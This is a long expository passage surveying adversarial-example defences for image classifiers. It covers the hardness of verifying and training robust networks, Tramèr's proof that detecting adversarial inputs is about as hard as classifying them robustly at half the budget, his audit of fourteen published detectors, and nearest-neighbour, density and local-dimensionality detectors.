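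The constant in the theorem looks slightly too strong. In the proof, n is the number of elements to cover, but the full network also needs units for each set and for computing maxima and minima. Counting these units could reduce the factor from ln n to a smaller constant multiple of ln n. The factor would still grow without limit, so no fixed ratio is achievable. This limit applies to the worst network of each size, but Weng and colleagues computed lower bounds within a factor of two to three of the exact distance on small networks they had trained, more than 10,000 times faster than the exact method.

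### Why robust training is harder still

For robust training, Marro and Lombardi ask whether any permitted parameters θ make the network locally robust at a given input c. Their proof starts from a formula with two groups of variables. The first group becomes the adjustable parameters, each restricted to 0 or 1, and the second becomes the input, encoded in the cube around c. The network answers "no" at c whatever the parameters are. Everywhere else it answers "yes" exactly when the formula is true. A choice of parameters is therefore robust at c if it makes the formula false for every setting of the second group. Deciding whether such a choice exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and the same problem underlies their result on fooling Counter-Attack.

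It is essential to the theorem that the trainer can only flip certain switches in an otherwise fixed network. A trainer who could change every weight could set them all to zero, making the network perfectly robust but useless, because it would give the same answer for every input. Real training differs from the theorem's setting because almost all the weights are free, but the network must also be accurate.

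Marro and Lombardi suggest that attackers keep breaking defences that rely on training partly because of the gap between NP and Σ₂ᵖ. They admit that the gap is a worst-case result, but argue by analogy that it is relevant, since "exists, for all" formulas are much harder to solve in practice than ordinary satisfiability problems. The explanation is plausible, but attacking is itself NP-complete, and simple gradient methods still routinely find adversarial examples. Since worst-case complexity predicts the attacker's effort so poorly, it may not predict the defender's any better.

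### Small, narrow and noisy networks

Theorists have tried restrictions meant to exclude the contrived networks these proofs use, but the problem remains hard under most of them.

Sälzer and Lange showed that one hidden layer is enough. In the construction above, the ReLU that joins the clauses is unnecessary, because the sum

Σⱼ (Cⱼ(x) − 1) − Σᵢ min(xᵢ, 1 − xᵢ)

reaches 0 only at a satisfying assignment and never exceeds −1 if there is none. The problem also remains NP-hard if all weights and biases come from a set of three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number. Trained networks easily meet such weak conditions, and Sälzer and Lange concluded that a practically useful class of networks with polynomial-time verification is unlikely to exist.

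Another possibility is that verification is hard only when the number of inputs, d, is large. Each ReLU in a single hidden layer divides the input space along a flat boundary, and the network is linear between boundaries, so it can be verified by listing all the regions and solving a linear program in each. The number of regions grows roughly like the number of ReLUs raised to the power d, which is manageable for three inputs but not for the 3,072 of a CIFAR-10 picture. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) all but rules out an algorithm that keeps d out of the exponent, by showing that brute-force enumeration is essentially the best possible in its dependence on d. With one hidden layer, this result holds even if each ReLU has only a constant number of non-zero weights, none of them very large.

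Depth can make the problem hard even with a single input. Each layer can fold the number line back on itself, so the number of linear pieces may double from layer to layer. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues proved in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) that verification is NP-complete for networks with one input between 0 and 1 and only four neurons per layer. They encode an assignment of true and false values as a single number in base 4, with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false. The assignment (true, false, true) becomes 0.131 in base 4, or 29/64. Because the digits 0 and 2 never occur, the codes have gaps between them, which allow a continuous function to read off the first digit. A continuous function could not do this in ordinary binary, because values just below and just above ½ start with different digits.

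Most numbers between 0 and 1 are not valid codes, just as most points of the cube are not corners. To exclude them, Bournez and colleagues built a block two neurons wide that, when applied n times, outputs zero only for inputs close to one of the 2ⁿ valid codes. It serves the same purpose as the penalty min(xᵢ, 1 − xᵢ) but doesn't need a neuron for each variable. With one neuron per layer, verification takes polynomial time. Whether it does for widths of two and three is an open question when the input may be any number between 0 and 1.

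*Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026), a companion paper by three of the same researchers, extends the result to smooth activation functions such as tanh and GELU. Exact verification with these functions can involve equations that nobody knows how to decide, so the paper allows a tolerance δ. The verifier only has to distinguish networks that bring some input within δ of a forbidden region from networks that never come within 2δ of it. This problem is still NP-complete at a width of six. If a single ReLU block of width four can be applied any number of times, whether its output ever enters a forbidden region is undecidable, because such a block can simulate any computer program.

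These constructions rely on exact weights, so a little noise might destroy the hard cases. Noise has a similar effect on the simplex method for linear programming, which is slow on specially designed problems but fast on average once they are randomly disturbed. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026), a technical report, tests this idea for networks with one hidden layer. An adversary chooses the network, and then Gaussian noise is added to every weight and bias.

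The single-layer sum above would fail under this noise, because its gap between satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas is 1 however many clauses there are, while the combined effect of the noise grows with the number of weights. In Soltanalian's network, the gap grows too. The network's largest output is (m − u)/3, where m is the number of clauses and u is the fewest that any assignment leaves false. He combines this with Johan Håstad's theorem that it is NP-hard to tell satisfiable formulas from formulas in which every assignment violates at least a tenth of the clauses. The largest output is m/3 for satisfiable formulas and at most 0.3m for the others, so a threshold halfway between has a margin of m/60 on either side.

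With noise of standard deviation 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005, the output almost always moves by less than this margin. The noise changes the right answer with probability at most e^(−m/8). A verifier that was fast on average over the noise would therefore give an efficient randomised method for every problem in NP, which few theorists think exists. Soltanalian says the theorem does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify, since an adversary still picks the starting network.

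Verification becomes even harder if the weights are uncertain. A network without ReLUs is easy to verify when its weights are known, because it computes a linear function. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) shows that if each weight is known only up to a tolerance, however tight, verifying even these networks is complete for the class ∃ℝ. This class consists of questions about whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, and it contains all of NP. The polynomials arise because uncertain weights in successive layers are multiplied together.

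### Networks that are easy to check

Some restrictions make exact verification tractable. If the number of ReLUs is at most some fixed k, a verifier can try all 2ᵏ combinations of active and inactive units and solve a linear program for each, as Sälzer and Lange noted. For k = 30, that means about a billion linear programs. In practice, k only needs to count the ReLUs that can switch between active and inactive within the neighbourhood, because the rest behave like linear units there. When the perturbation budget is small, often few ReLUs can switch.

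Verification is also easy for some simpler classifiers. A degree-2 polynomial threshold function chooses between two labels according to the sign of a quadratic polynomial in the inputs. Marro and Lombardi credit Awasthi and colleagues (2019) with a polynomial-time algorithm that either proves such a classifier robust or finds an adversarial example. Whether an efficient algorithm can be exact depends on the norm. In the ℓ2 norm, verification means maximising a quadratic function over a ball, which standard methods do efficiently. In the ℓ∞ norm, the ball is a cube, and maximising a quadratic function over a cube includes Max-Cut, the NP-hard problem of splitting a network of points into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A fast algorithm for the ℓ∞ norm must therefore be approximate, unless P = NP. For instance, it might prove robustness at one radius or find an adversarial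 example at a somewhat larger one.

Designers can also build networks that are easier to verify. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* mentions training methods that guarantee efficient verification, and special architectures such as input-convex neural networks. The output of an input-convex network is a convex function of its input, so a computer can efficiently find the lowest output over a ball of inputs and check that it is above a threshold. Checking that the output stays below a threshold requires maximising a convex function, which is hard in general.

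### From hard verification to hard detection

An exact check of local robustness at radius ε stops every attack within that radius, but no efficient method can perform this check on every network unless P = NP. A detector does not have to decide local robustness exactly, so this result does not rule out efficient detection.

Hard verification can still favour the attacker. Suppose the network is built from a satisfiable formula, and the genuine input is a corner encoding a satisfying assignment, which the network correctly labels "yes". The attacker moves the input to c, where the answer is "no". This takes no search, because the attacker started from the satisfying assignment. A defender who sees only c and wants to prove that the network is not robust there has to solve the NP-complete problem of finding such an assignment.

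But the defender can refuse c without proving anything. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the refusal was unnecessary, but it affects only one input. Robust accuracy with detection is an average over ordinary inputs, and the completeness theorems do not show how many ordinary inputs resemble c. A detector could refuse all the hard cases and still score well if they were rare.

To prove that no efficient detector works, one would need a task in which an attacker can efficiently turn a large share of ordinary inputs into hard cases. NP-completeness is not enough, because an NP-complete problem can still be easy on almost every instance that arises. Some learning problems built from cryptography are hard in this way, under stronger assumptions than P ≠ NP. Marro and Lombardi consider average-case results very important but note that such results are difficult to prove except in special settings.

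The defender also chooses the network, whereas in the theorems an adversary does. A defender who deploys a network with a known Lipschitz constant can apply the margin test to each input, using about as much computation as running the network once. This is consistent with the hardness results because the test rejects some inputs at which the network is robust. The defender has to measure whether it rejects too many, since the completeness theorems give no estimate.

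## The case that detection is no easier than robust classification

Tramèr argues that detecting adversarial examples keeps most of the difficulty of classifying them robustly, even though a detector may refuse an altered input that a robust classifier has to label correctly. Many researchers took up detection because it looked easier and robust classifiers had proved so hard to build. Tramèr compares two hypothetical claims about CIFAR-10. One team reports a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, and another reports a detector with 90% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255. Specialists in 2022 would have doubted the first claim at once, because the best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79%. They had no comparable benchmark for the second. Tramèr proves the two claims are equivalent if running time does not matter.

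### Turning a detector into a classifier

Suppose a detector has robust risk with detection β at budget ε. Tramèr's first theorem turns it into a classifier that never refuses and has robust risk at most β at budget ε/2. Given a possibly altered input x̂, the classifier follows these steps:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If the detector gives a label, return it.
2. If the detector refuses, search for an input x′ within ε/2 of x̂ that the detector accepts, and return the label of x′.
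3. If there is no such input, return a random label.

Suppose the detector is robust on an unaltered input x with true label y. It then labels x correctly, and it either answers y or refuses on every input within ε of x. An attacker moves x by at most ε/2, to x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, it answers y. If it refuses, the search will still find an accepted input, because the detector accepts x and x lies within ε/2 of x̂. The search may find another input x′ first, but by the triangle inequality x′ is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the detector labels it y too. The classifier therefore labels every x̂ within ε/2 of x correctly. It also does at least as well as the detector on unaltered inputs, since it copies every label the detector gives.

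The argument resembles one about error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111. If noise flips one or two of the bits, the result is neither of these, so the receiver can detect up to two errors. It can correct only one, by choosing whichever of 000 and 111 is nearer. In general, a code that detects a given number of errors can correct half as many. In Tramèr's construction, the unaltered inputs correspond to valid messages, and searching for a nearby accepted input corresponds to choosing the nearest valid message.

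### Turning a classifier into a detector

The second theorem turns a classifier with robust risk β at budget ε/2 into a detector with robust risk at most β at budget ε. The detector applies the exact check from the case for certification, but at radius ε/2, so it refuses an input only if some point within that radius has a different label.

On the number line, with the decision boundary at 1.0 and a budget of 0.2, the full-radius check rejected the unaltered input at 0.85. A check of radius 0.1 accepts this input because every point from 0.75 to 0.95 is labeled A. The attacker can move the input as far as 1.05, so an altered input with the wrong label B must lie between 1.0 and 1.05. All those points are within 0.1 of the boundary, so the detector rejects them.

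The general proof uses a midpoint. Suppose the classifier gives the right label y everywhere within ε/2 of x, so the detector accepts x. Suppose also that an attacker finds an x̂ within ε of x that the detector accepts with a wrong label j. Because the detector accepts x̂, the classifier must output j everywhere within ε/2 of it. But the midpoint (x + x̂)/2 is within ε/2 of both inputs, so its label would have to be both y and j, which is impossible. In the attack from 0.85 to 1.05, the midpoint 0.95 has label A, so the detector rejects 1.05.

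With the half-radius check, robust accuracy with detection at ε equals the classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2. For the CIFAR-10 classifier that Tramèr used as a benchmark, an exact check would therefore score about 79% at 8/255. The detector would answer only those same images correctly when they are unaltered, which is a drawback of the second construction because the classifier's ordinary accuracy is higher.

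Halving the radius also gives up a guarantee. For example, the half-radius check refuses an unaltered input at 0.95, but an attacker can move that input to 1.15. Everything from 1.05 to 1.25 has the label B, so the detector accepts the wrong answer. The full-radius check would refuse the altered input. This difference does not affect the score, because refusing an unaltered input already counts as a failure. A defender for whom wrong answers are much worse than refusals may still prefer the full radius.

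Tramèr states the second theorem for an arbitrary metric, but the proof needs a midpoint, which some metrics lack. Suppose distance is the number of changed words in a text and the attacker may change one. Half of one change allows no change at all, so the check compares the text only with itself and accepts everything. Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) make the requirement explicit in a related theorem in *Two Heads are Better than One*, which requires that the attacker's alterations be reversible and that each can be split into equal smaller steps. The ordinary norms meet both conditions. Adversarial patches, which replace a block of neighbouring pixels, are a problem for both of Tramèr's theorems. He notes that patch size is not a metric, because two patches in different places do not add up to one larger patch.

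### How far the check should reach

Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, generalise the second theorem for tasks with two labels. Their detector refuses every input within δε of the decision boundary, where δ is a number between 0 and 1. At budget ε, its robust risk with detection is at most the classifier's ordinary robust risk at budget

max{ δε, (1 − δ)ε }.

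Increasing δ blocks more attacks but also rejects more unaltered inputs. The bound is lowest at δ = ½, the value used in Tramèr's check. At δ = 1, the guarantee is no better than the classifier's alone.

Chen and colleagues also question the score, which counts every refusal of an altered input as a success. Their example is CCAT, a training method from 2020. On MNIST, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, CCAT had 75.5% robust accuracy with detection and refused only 1.82% of unaltered test images. Yet for 99.3% of the test images, it refused some alteration no larger than 0.02. An attacker could therefore disable the system with changes a twentieth of the permitted size.

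They therefore count a refusal as a failure if the alteration is no larger than αε, where α is between 0 and 1. The bound then becomes the classifier's robust risk at budget

max{ (α + δ)ε, (1 − δ)ε }.

The best choice is δ = (1 − α)/2, which makes this budget (1 + α)ε/2. If refusals are never penalized, a classifier robust at ε/2 is enough. If they are penalized for alterations up to ε/2, the classifier must be robust at 3ε/4. If they are always penalized, the detector has no advantage. The factor of two between detection and classification therefore depends on which refusals are penalized.

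### Limits that carry over to detectors

Both of Tramèr's constructions change only how a trained model produces its outputs, so they need no further training examples, but they can take an enormous amount of computing time. The first searches a ball around the input for a point that the detector accepts. The second has to decide whether the model is locally robust at radius ε/2, which is coNP-complete for ReLU networks.

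As a result, any limit on robust classification that holds for all classifiers, however slow, also applies to detectors. Tsipras and colleagues proved in 2019 that in certain tasks a classifier with high ordinary accuracy must have a high robust risk. If that risk is at least β at budget ε, then a detector with the same ordinary accuracy must have a robust risk of at least β at budget 2ε. Otherwise, one could use the first theorem to convert the detector into a classifier that the 2019 result rules out. Tramèr's paper gives the detector's budget as ε/2, but his theorem supports only 2ε.

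The same reasoning applies to data requirements. In 2018 Schmidt and colleagues proved that, in an artificial task where each class follows a Gaussian distribution, robust classification needs more training examples than ordinary classification, regardless of computing power. This requirement also holds for a detector on that task, though again at twice the perturbation budget. Tramèr also includes his 2019 result with Boneh on the conflict between resisting one kind of alteration and resisting another.

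General guarantees from learning theory also suggest that detection is no easier than robust classification, but this evidence is weaker. The guarantees depend on the VC dimension of a class of classifiers, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For robust classification without refusals, the standard guarantee requires a number of examples that grows exponentially with the VC dimension. Palumbo and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for classifiers that may refuse, and the number it requires is also exponential, in the VC dimension of a related class. Both guarantees give a sufficient number of examples, but a better learning method might need fewer, so they do not rule out the possibility that allowing refusals reduces the data needed.

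Limits on the computing time needed for robust classification do not necessarily apply to detection. Bubeck and colleagues (2018) and Garg and colleagues (2020) constructed tasks in which robust classifiers exist but, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can learn one. An efficient detector for such a task would yield only an inefficient classifier, which contradicts neither result. Tramèr states explicitly that his theorems do not rule out such a detector.

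### The audit of fourteen detectors

Tramèr used the first theorem to examine 14 published detectors, many of which apply a standard statistical test to a network's internal features. He compared each claim of robust accuracy with detection at ε to the best robust accuracy any classifier had achieved at ε/2.

Most of the papers did not report robust accuracy with detection, so he calculated a lower bound from the error rates they gave. The robust risk is at most the sum of the false positive rate, the share of attacks missed, and the classifier's ordinary error rate. For Raghuram and colleagues' 2021 detector, these rates were 20%, 19% and 5% on CIFAR-10, which implies a robust accuracy of at least 56%. The implied accuracy could be higher, because the sum may count some images twice.

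Miller and colleagues (2019) reported results on CIFAR-10 that correspond to 75% robust accuracy with detection against ℓ2 attacks of size up to 2.9. If that were right, anyone could build a classifier for attacks of size up to 1.45 by running their detector and, whenever it refused an image, searching all images within 1.45 for one it accepts. This classifier would be right on at least 75% of images under every such attack, while the best classifier known at the time reached 30%. So either their results implied a classifier with more than double the best known robust accuracy, or a stronger attack would defeat the detector.

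The claims in 12 of the 14 papers implied a classifier better than any then known. The table gives six of the comparisons, from Miller and colleagues, Lee and colleagues (2018), Li and colleagues (2019), Ma and Liu (2019), and Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017).

| Detector | Dataset and norm | Detector's budget ε | Implied accuracy at ε/2 | Best classifier at ε/2 in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
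| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Li and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 26/255 | 80% | 44% |
| Ma and Liu | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
| Ma and Liu | ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 2/255 | 68% | 55% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 10/255 | 76% | 30% |

Tramèr describes all 12 implied classifiers as far better than the state of the art, but that is too strong for three of them. The classifiers implied by the detectors of Grosse, Feinman and Yu and their colleagues beat the best existing classifier by only four, seven and two percentage points, respectively. The other nine beat it by at least 11 points.

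Raghuram and colleagues' detection claim for MNIST fails even without the theorem. Their reported error rates imply a robust accuracy of 74% against ℓ2 changes of up to 8.9. That limit is much more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker can often replace the picture with a genuine picture of a different digit, which no detector could recognize as an attack.

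The usual explanation is weak testing. Most of the papers measured how well the detector caught a fixed set of attacks, and Tramèr treated those results as estimates of worst-case performance. The measurements may have been accurate for the attacks tested, but the audit makes it implausible that they hold for attackers in general. Other researchers later broke several of these detectors with stronger attacks.

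The verdicts depend on the best classifiers of the time, so later progress could overturn them. Most of the ℓ∞ comparisons in the table still hold against the networks in *VanillaBench*. On CIFAR-10, the most robust of these networks scores 64% at 8/255, and it would score no higher at the 10/255 and 13/255 used to judge Lee's and Li's detectors. The benchmark omits some strong networks, since Chen and colleagues put the best CIFAR-10 result at about 67% in 2023, but that is also well short of 80%. Ma and Liu's implied 96% on CIFAR-10 is higher than the accuracy of any network in *VanillaBench* even on unaltered images. On ImageNet, Hendrycks and Gimpel's 76% at 5/255 is higher than the top score of 64%, which is for the smaller radius of 4/255.

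Ma and Liu's ImageNet claim implies a robust accuracy of 68% at 1/255. A network that scores 64% at 4/255 must score at least 64% at the smaller budget, so the gap has shrunk from 13 points in 2022 to at most four, and may have disappeared. Their claim may therefore no longer imply a record, though this does not show that their detector works. The ℓ∞ benchmarks cannot settle the ℓ2 comparisons, including Miller's.

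### Certified detectors

Certified defences allow a cleaner comparison between detection and robust classification because stronger attacks cannot overturn a certified result. In *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021) trained a network with an extra "abstain" output. For each certified image, they proved that every alteration within the budget leads to either the right label or abstention. They wanted proofs because adaptive attacks had broken most earlier detectors.

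Tramèr compared a certified detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues with a certified classifier that Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2020, using results on CIFAR-10. The classifier had a certified robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255. By the second theorem, an inefficient detector built from it would have the same scores at 8/255 and 16/255. The detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues, which runs efficiently, achieved 37% and 32% at those budgets. The similar scores suggest that certified detection was about as hard as certified classification at half the budget, and that in this case making the detector efficient lowered robust accuracy by only one or two percentage points.

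Two pairs of numbers from one dataset are weak evidence for a general rule, and they come from methods published in 2020 and 2021. Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, later improved the detector by giving it several abstain outputs. They also had to change the training to spread altered images more evenly across these outputs, because the network otherwise assigned nearly all the images to a few of them. Such progress is consistent with the theorems, which imply that any better detector could be converted into an equally accurate but slow classifier.

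### Could computing power make up for missing data?

A natural objection is that the classifiers in the audit are far too slow to be practical. If slow robust classifiers are much easier to build than fast ones, a detector that implies a slow one would not be surprising, and it would be unfair to compare that classifier with existing fast ones.

Tramèr concedes that nobody knows whether this is true, but he thinks the evidence is against it. The theorem about Gaussian classes holds even with unlimited computing power. Real networks also seem to be limited more by data than by computation. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training images, but the network still fails on many new ones. Finally, the slow classifier in his construction starts from an ordinary trained detector and uses its extra computation only to search when it classifies an input. Someone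 with unlimited computing power for training should be able to do at least as well.

The tasks constructed by Bubeck and Garg and their colleagues are exceptions, because an efficient learner cannot succeed at them, though one with unlimited computation can. Tramèr replies that such tasks are unnatural, and that some efficient robust process must exist for natural images because people easily recognise slightly altered photographs. But this shows only that slow methods are not necessary in principle. Researchers who do not know how human vision does this could still find a slow method more easily than an efficient one.

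Certification is one case where slow computation helps. Given unlimited time, one could certify any robust classifier by checking every point in the neighbourhood, so Tramèr puts less weight on his theorems for certified defences. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) write in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* that companies are also using more computation when their models answer, partly in the hope of making them safer. If that approach produced much more robust image classifiers, the audit would lose some of its force. For now, an implied record is a good reason to attack a detector harder before trusting it, but it does not refute the detector.

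### The search for an efficient reduction

Tramèr's main open problem is whether an efficient detector can be turned into an efficient classifier. He thinks his own method is unlikely to achieve this, because it has to search for a nearby input that a neural network accepts, which is a non-convex optimisation problem. For the reverse conversion, from classifier to detector, certificates and heuristic attacks can already approximate the half-radius check efficiently.

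Palumbo and colleagues tried a heuristic check in a setting where the defender may retrain the network on the incoming, possibly altered inputs before labelling them. For two-label tasks, they proved that combining this retraining with the option to refuse inputs reduces the amount of data needed from exponential to linear in the VC dimension. The theorem assumes that some classifier in the class is perfectly robust at ⅔ε, whereas the earlier guarantee for retraining without refusals required robustness at 2ε. It may not apply in practice, because the defender has to find a classifier that is robust around every input received, and there may not be one.

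Their working version retrains a small network and refuses an input if a standard attack can change the predicted label within ε/4. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255, its robust accuracy with detection was 73.9%, compared with 51.6% without refusals. They note that the result passes Tramèr's test, since 73.9% is below the 79% that classifiers had reached at 4/255. The attacker cannot see the retrained network and has to develop attacks on substitutes, so a better-informed attacker might reduce the accuracy further.

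It is unclear how much refusals add without retraining. An ordinary adversarially trained network had 44.8% without refusals. One of the paper's tables gives 63.4% for such a network with refusals, and another gives 45.8%, apparently for the same kind of attack. The approximate check added either about 19 percentage points or one, depending on which table is right.

Gluch and Goldwasser prove an equivalence that does preserve running time, but for a different pair of tasks. In their model, a trainer publishes a classifier f, and an attacker replies with a batch of any inputs, with no perturbation limit ε. In defence by detection, the defender must flag the batch if f makes too many mistakes on it. In defence by mitigation, the defender must either flag the batch or supply new answers that are nearly all correct.

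A detector becomes a mitigator if it outputs f's answers along with its flag. To turn a mitigator into a detector, the defender compares the mitigator's answers with f's and flags the batch if the mitigator flags it or if many answers differ. This works for classification because each input has only one right answer, so correct new answers must differ from f's wrong ones. Neither conversion involves a search, so both keep the running time and the number of samples nearly unchanged. But the mitigator may still refuse to answer, while Tramèr's classifier must always answer, so the result does not provide the efficient reduction he asked for.

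A result about backdoors gives some reason to doubt that detection is no easier than robust classification in general. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) considers models with a hidden flaw that makes them answer wrongly on a particular trigger input. Some of these models are decision trees, which ask yes-or-no questions about an input's n bits until they reach a leaf with an answer. The defender counts the questions the tree asked and rejects the input if there were too many. When inputs are uniformly random, a leaf that is k questions deep receives a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of them, so a tree of moderate size sends few ordinary inputs to very deep leaves. The check needs no training examples, while methods for learning such trees generally need at least linearly many. Detection is therefore faster than learning in this setting, but the trigger need not lie within any distance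 ε of an ordinary input, and nobody has shown the same for small alterations to a neural network's inputs.

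## The case for comparing inputs with known data and nearby boundaries

Counting a decision tree's questions works as a check because ordinary inputs seldom reach the deepest leaves. Many detectors of adversarial examples rely on a similar assumption, that an attack moves an input to a place where ordinary inputs are rare. Some compare the input with stored training examples and flag it if the most similar ones have other labels. Others flag it if it is unusually close to a decision boundary. These checks are usually fast, and they use information about ordinary data, which certificates do not. But most of them don't guarantee that an attack within the budget will fail.

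### Confidence without support

A neural network usually converts its scores z₁, …, z_C into probabilities with the softmax formula:

p_j = e^(z_j) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_C)).

A classifier's output probabilities add up to 1 for every input, even one that fits none of the labels. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) gives the example of an insurer's model with three outputs: high risk of cancer, high risk of diabetes and low risk. If the model receives the records of a nearsighted patient, it still has to output one of the three. Better training would not solve this problem, because nothing checks whether the model should answer at all.

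Papernot's remedy is admission control, an idea from computer security. Under one of Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles, a system should refuse access by default and grant it only for a positive reason. Conventional systems enforce this with a reference monitor, which checks each request before it reaches the protected resource. Papernot proposes running the model in a sandbox, examining the input and the answer together, and releasing the answer only if the pair passes a test. He thinks such a test is necessary even after developers have verified a model, because a verified model can still be vulnerable, just as a program can comply with its security policy and still contain a buffer overflow.

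An attacker can manipulate a model's confidence, which is the most obvious thing to check. Suppose three labels have scores of 2, 1 and 0, which gives the top label a probability of 67%. If an alteration multiplies all the scores by five, that probability rises to 99%, although the ranking has not changed. High confidence means only that no other label on the list fits nearly as well, not that the training data contained anything like the input. Papernot therefore suggests measuring how much support an answer has in the training data. He thinks attackers could probably adapt to a simple confidence threshold, although this would take effort.

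### Deep k-Nearest Neighbours

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, measure support with stored training examples. They leave the trained network unchanged and look at its internal representations, the lists of numbers that each layer outputs. The altered panda still looks like a panda when it enters the network, but the last layer labels it a gibbon. At some layer, then, its representation must have moved away from those of other pandas and towards those of gibbons. The method looks for this change:

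1. Before deployment, run every training example through the network and store each layer's output with the example's label.
2. For a new input x, find the k stored examples at each layer whose outputs are most similar to the output for x.
3. For each possible label j, count the neighbours, across all layers, that have a label other than j. This count, α(x, j), is the nonconformity of the label.
4. Compare α(x, j) with a calibration set of labelled examples held out from training, each scored with its true label. The p-value p_j(x) is the share of calibration scores that are at least as large as α(x, j).
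5. Return the label with the largest p-value. That p-value is the credibility of the answer.

For example, suppose a network has three layers, we use five neighbours at each, and ten calibration examples have the scores 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5 and 7.

| | Unaltered panda | Altered panda |
|---|---|---|
| Panda neighbours at layers 1, 2 and 3 | 5, 5, 4 | 4, 2, 0 |
| Gibbon neighbours at layers 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 3, 5 |
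| α for "panda" | 1 | 9 |
| α for "gibbon" | 14 | 6 |
| p-value for "panda" | 0.7 | 0 |
| p-value for "gibbon" | 0 | 0.1 |
| Answer and credibility | Panda, 0.7 | Gibbon, 0.1 |

The method still gives the altered picture the wrong label, but with a credibility of only 0.1, because few calibration examples had so many neighbours that disagreed with their label. A detector with a threshold of 0.2 would reject the picture. Papernot and McDaniel also define confidence, which is 1 minus the second-largest p-value. It equals 1 for both pictures, so it cannot be used to distinguish them.

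A credibility threshold limits the false positive rate. If an unaltered input comes from the same source as the calibration examples, its score for the true label is equally likely to take any rank among theirs. Credibility is never smaller than the true label's p-value, so a threshold of 0.1 refuses at most about 10% of such inputs. The threshold doesn't guarantee a similar limit on errors for altered inputs, because the attacker chooses them. An exact certificate limits missed attacks but not false positives.

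Papernot and McDaniel used 75 neighbours per layer and calibration sets of 750 or 850 examples. They sped up the search with locality-sensitive hashing, which groups similar lists of numbers so that the program compares each input with only a few candidates. On unaltered handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and traffic signs (GTSRB), the method was about as accurate as the network alone. When they gave the digit classifier letters, which were unfamiliar to it, credibility averaged 6%, while the softmax probability of the top label averaged 33%.

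The neighbour method's accuracy on altered images depended heavily on the attack. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that makes the network mislabel an image, the network labelled 0.7% of the digits correctly and the neighbour method 94.4%. On traffic signs, the figures were 3.0% and 74.5%. Against the Basic Iterative Method, which repeats the one-step attack many times, the neighbour method labelled only 16.8% of digits and 13.6% of traffic signs correctly. The Carlini-Wagner examples had fewer neighbours with the network's wrong label, which probably explains why the method labelled so many of them correctly.

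Most of the wrong answers had low credibility. For the traffic signs, credibility was below 0.5 on most altered images, but rejecting every image below that threshold could also reject up to about half of the unaltered ones. All three standard attacks in this comparison also targeted the underlying network, not the neighbour search.

The neighbours can help a person review refused inputs. Papernot and McDaniel examined a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football, which an ImageNet classifier labels "basketball". The closest training images showed basketball players, with a ball of similar colour in the air. Cropping out the ball changed the label to "racket", and the neighbours then showed tennis players on grass.

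### Density and local dimension

Counting labels ignores how far away the neighbours are. Every input has 75 nearest neighbours, however remote, and they may happen to agree. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, use distance instead. If the network gives x the label t, they compute

K(x) = Σᵢ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²),

where the sum covers the training examples with label t and φ is the output of the last hidden layer. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly an example's contribution fades with distance. With σ = 1, examples at distances 0.5, 1 and 2 contribute 0.78, 0.37 and 0.02, for a total of 1.17. If the distances are 2, 2 and 3, the total is about 0.04, and a detector would flag the input.

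The method assumes that ordinary images lie on a thin, curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible images, and that attacks push images off it. An altered image has a low density if it is far from the training examples of its new label, but it may have a normal density if it is close to those examples without being on their manifold. On CIFAR-10, the altered image had a lower density than the original in 70–99% of cases, depending on the attack. However, a detector doesn't have the original for comparison, so a drop in density helps only if the result is below the usual range.

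*Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) shows that kernel density can fail to distinguish an adversarial point from an ordinary one. In its example, the two points have the same kernel density and the same average distance to their 50 nearby neighbours. The ordinary point's neighbours lie along a narrow band, while the adversarial point's neighbours spread out in more directions. Local intrinsic dimensionality measures this spread.

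The idea comes from how volume grows. If doubling the radius around a point brings in four times as many neighbours, the data are locally two-dimensional, and if it brings in eight times as many, they are three-dimensional. Let F(r) be the probability that a random example lies within distance r of x. The local intrinsic dimensionality is the limit of r·F′(r)/F(r) as r shrinks to zero. Ma and colleagues estimate it from the distances r₁ ≤ … ≤ r_k to the k nearest neighbours:

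LID(x) = −[ (1/k) Σᵢ ln(rᵢ/r_k) ]⁻¹.

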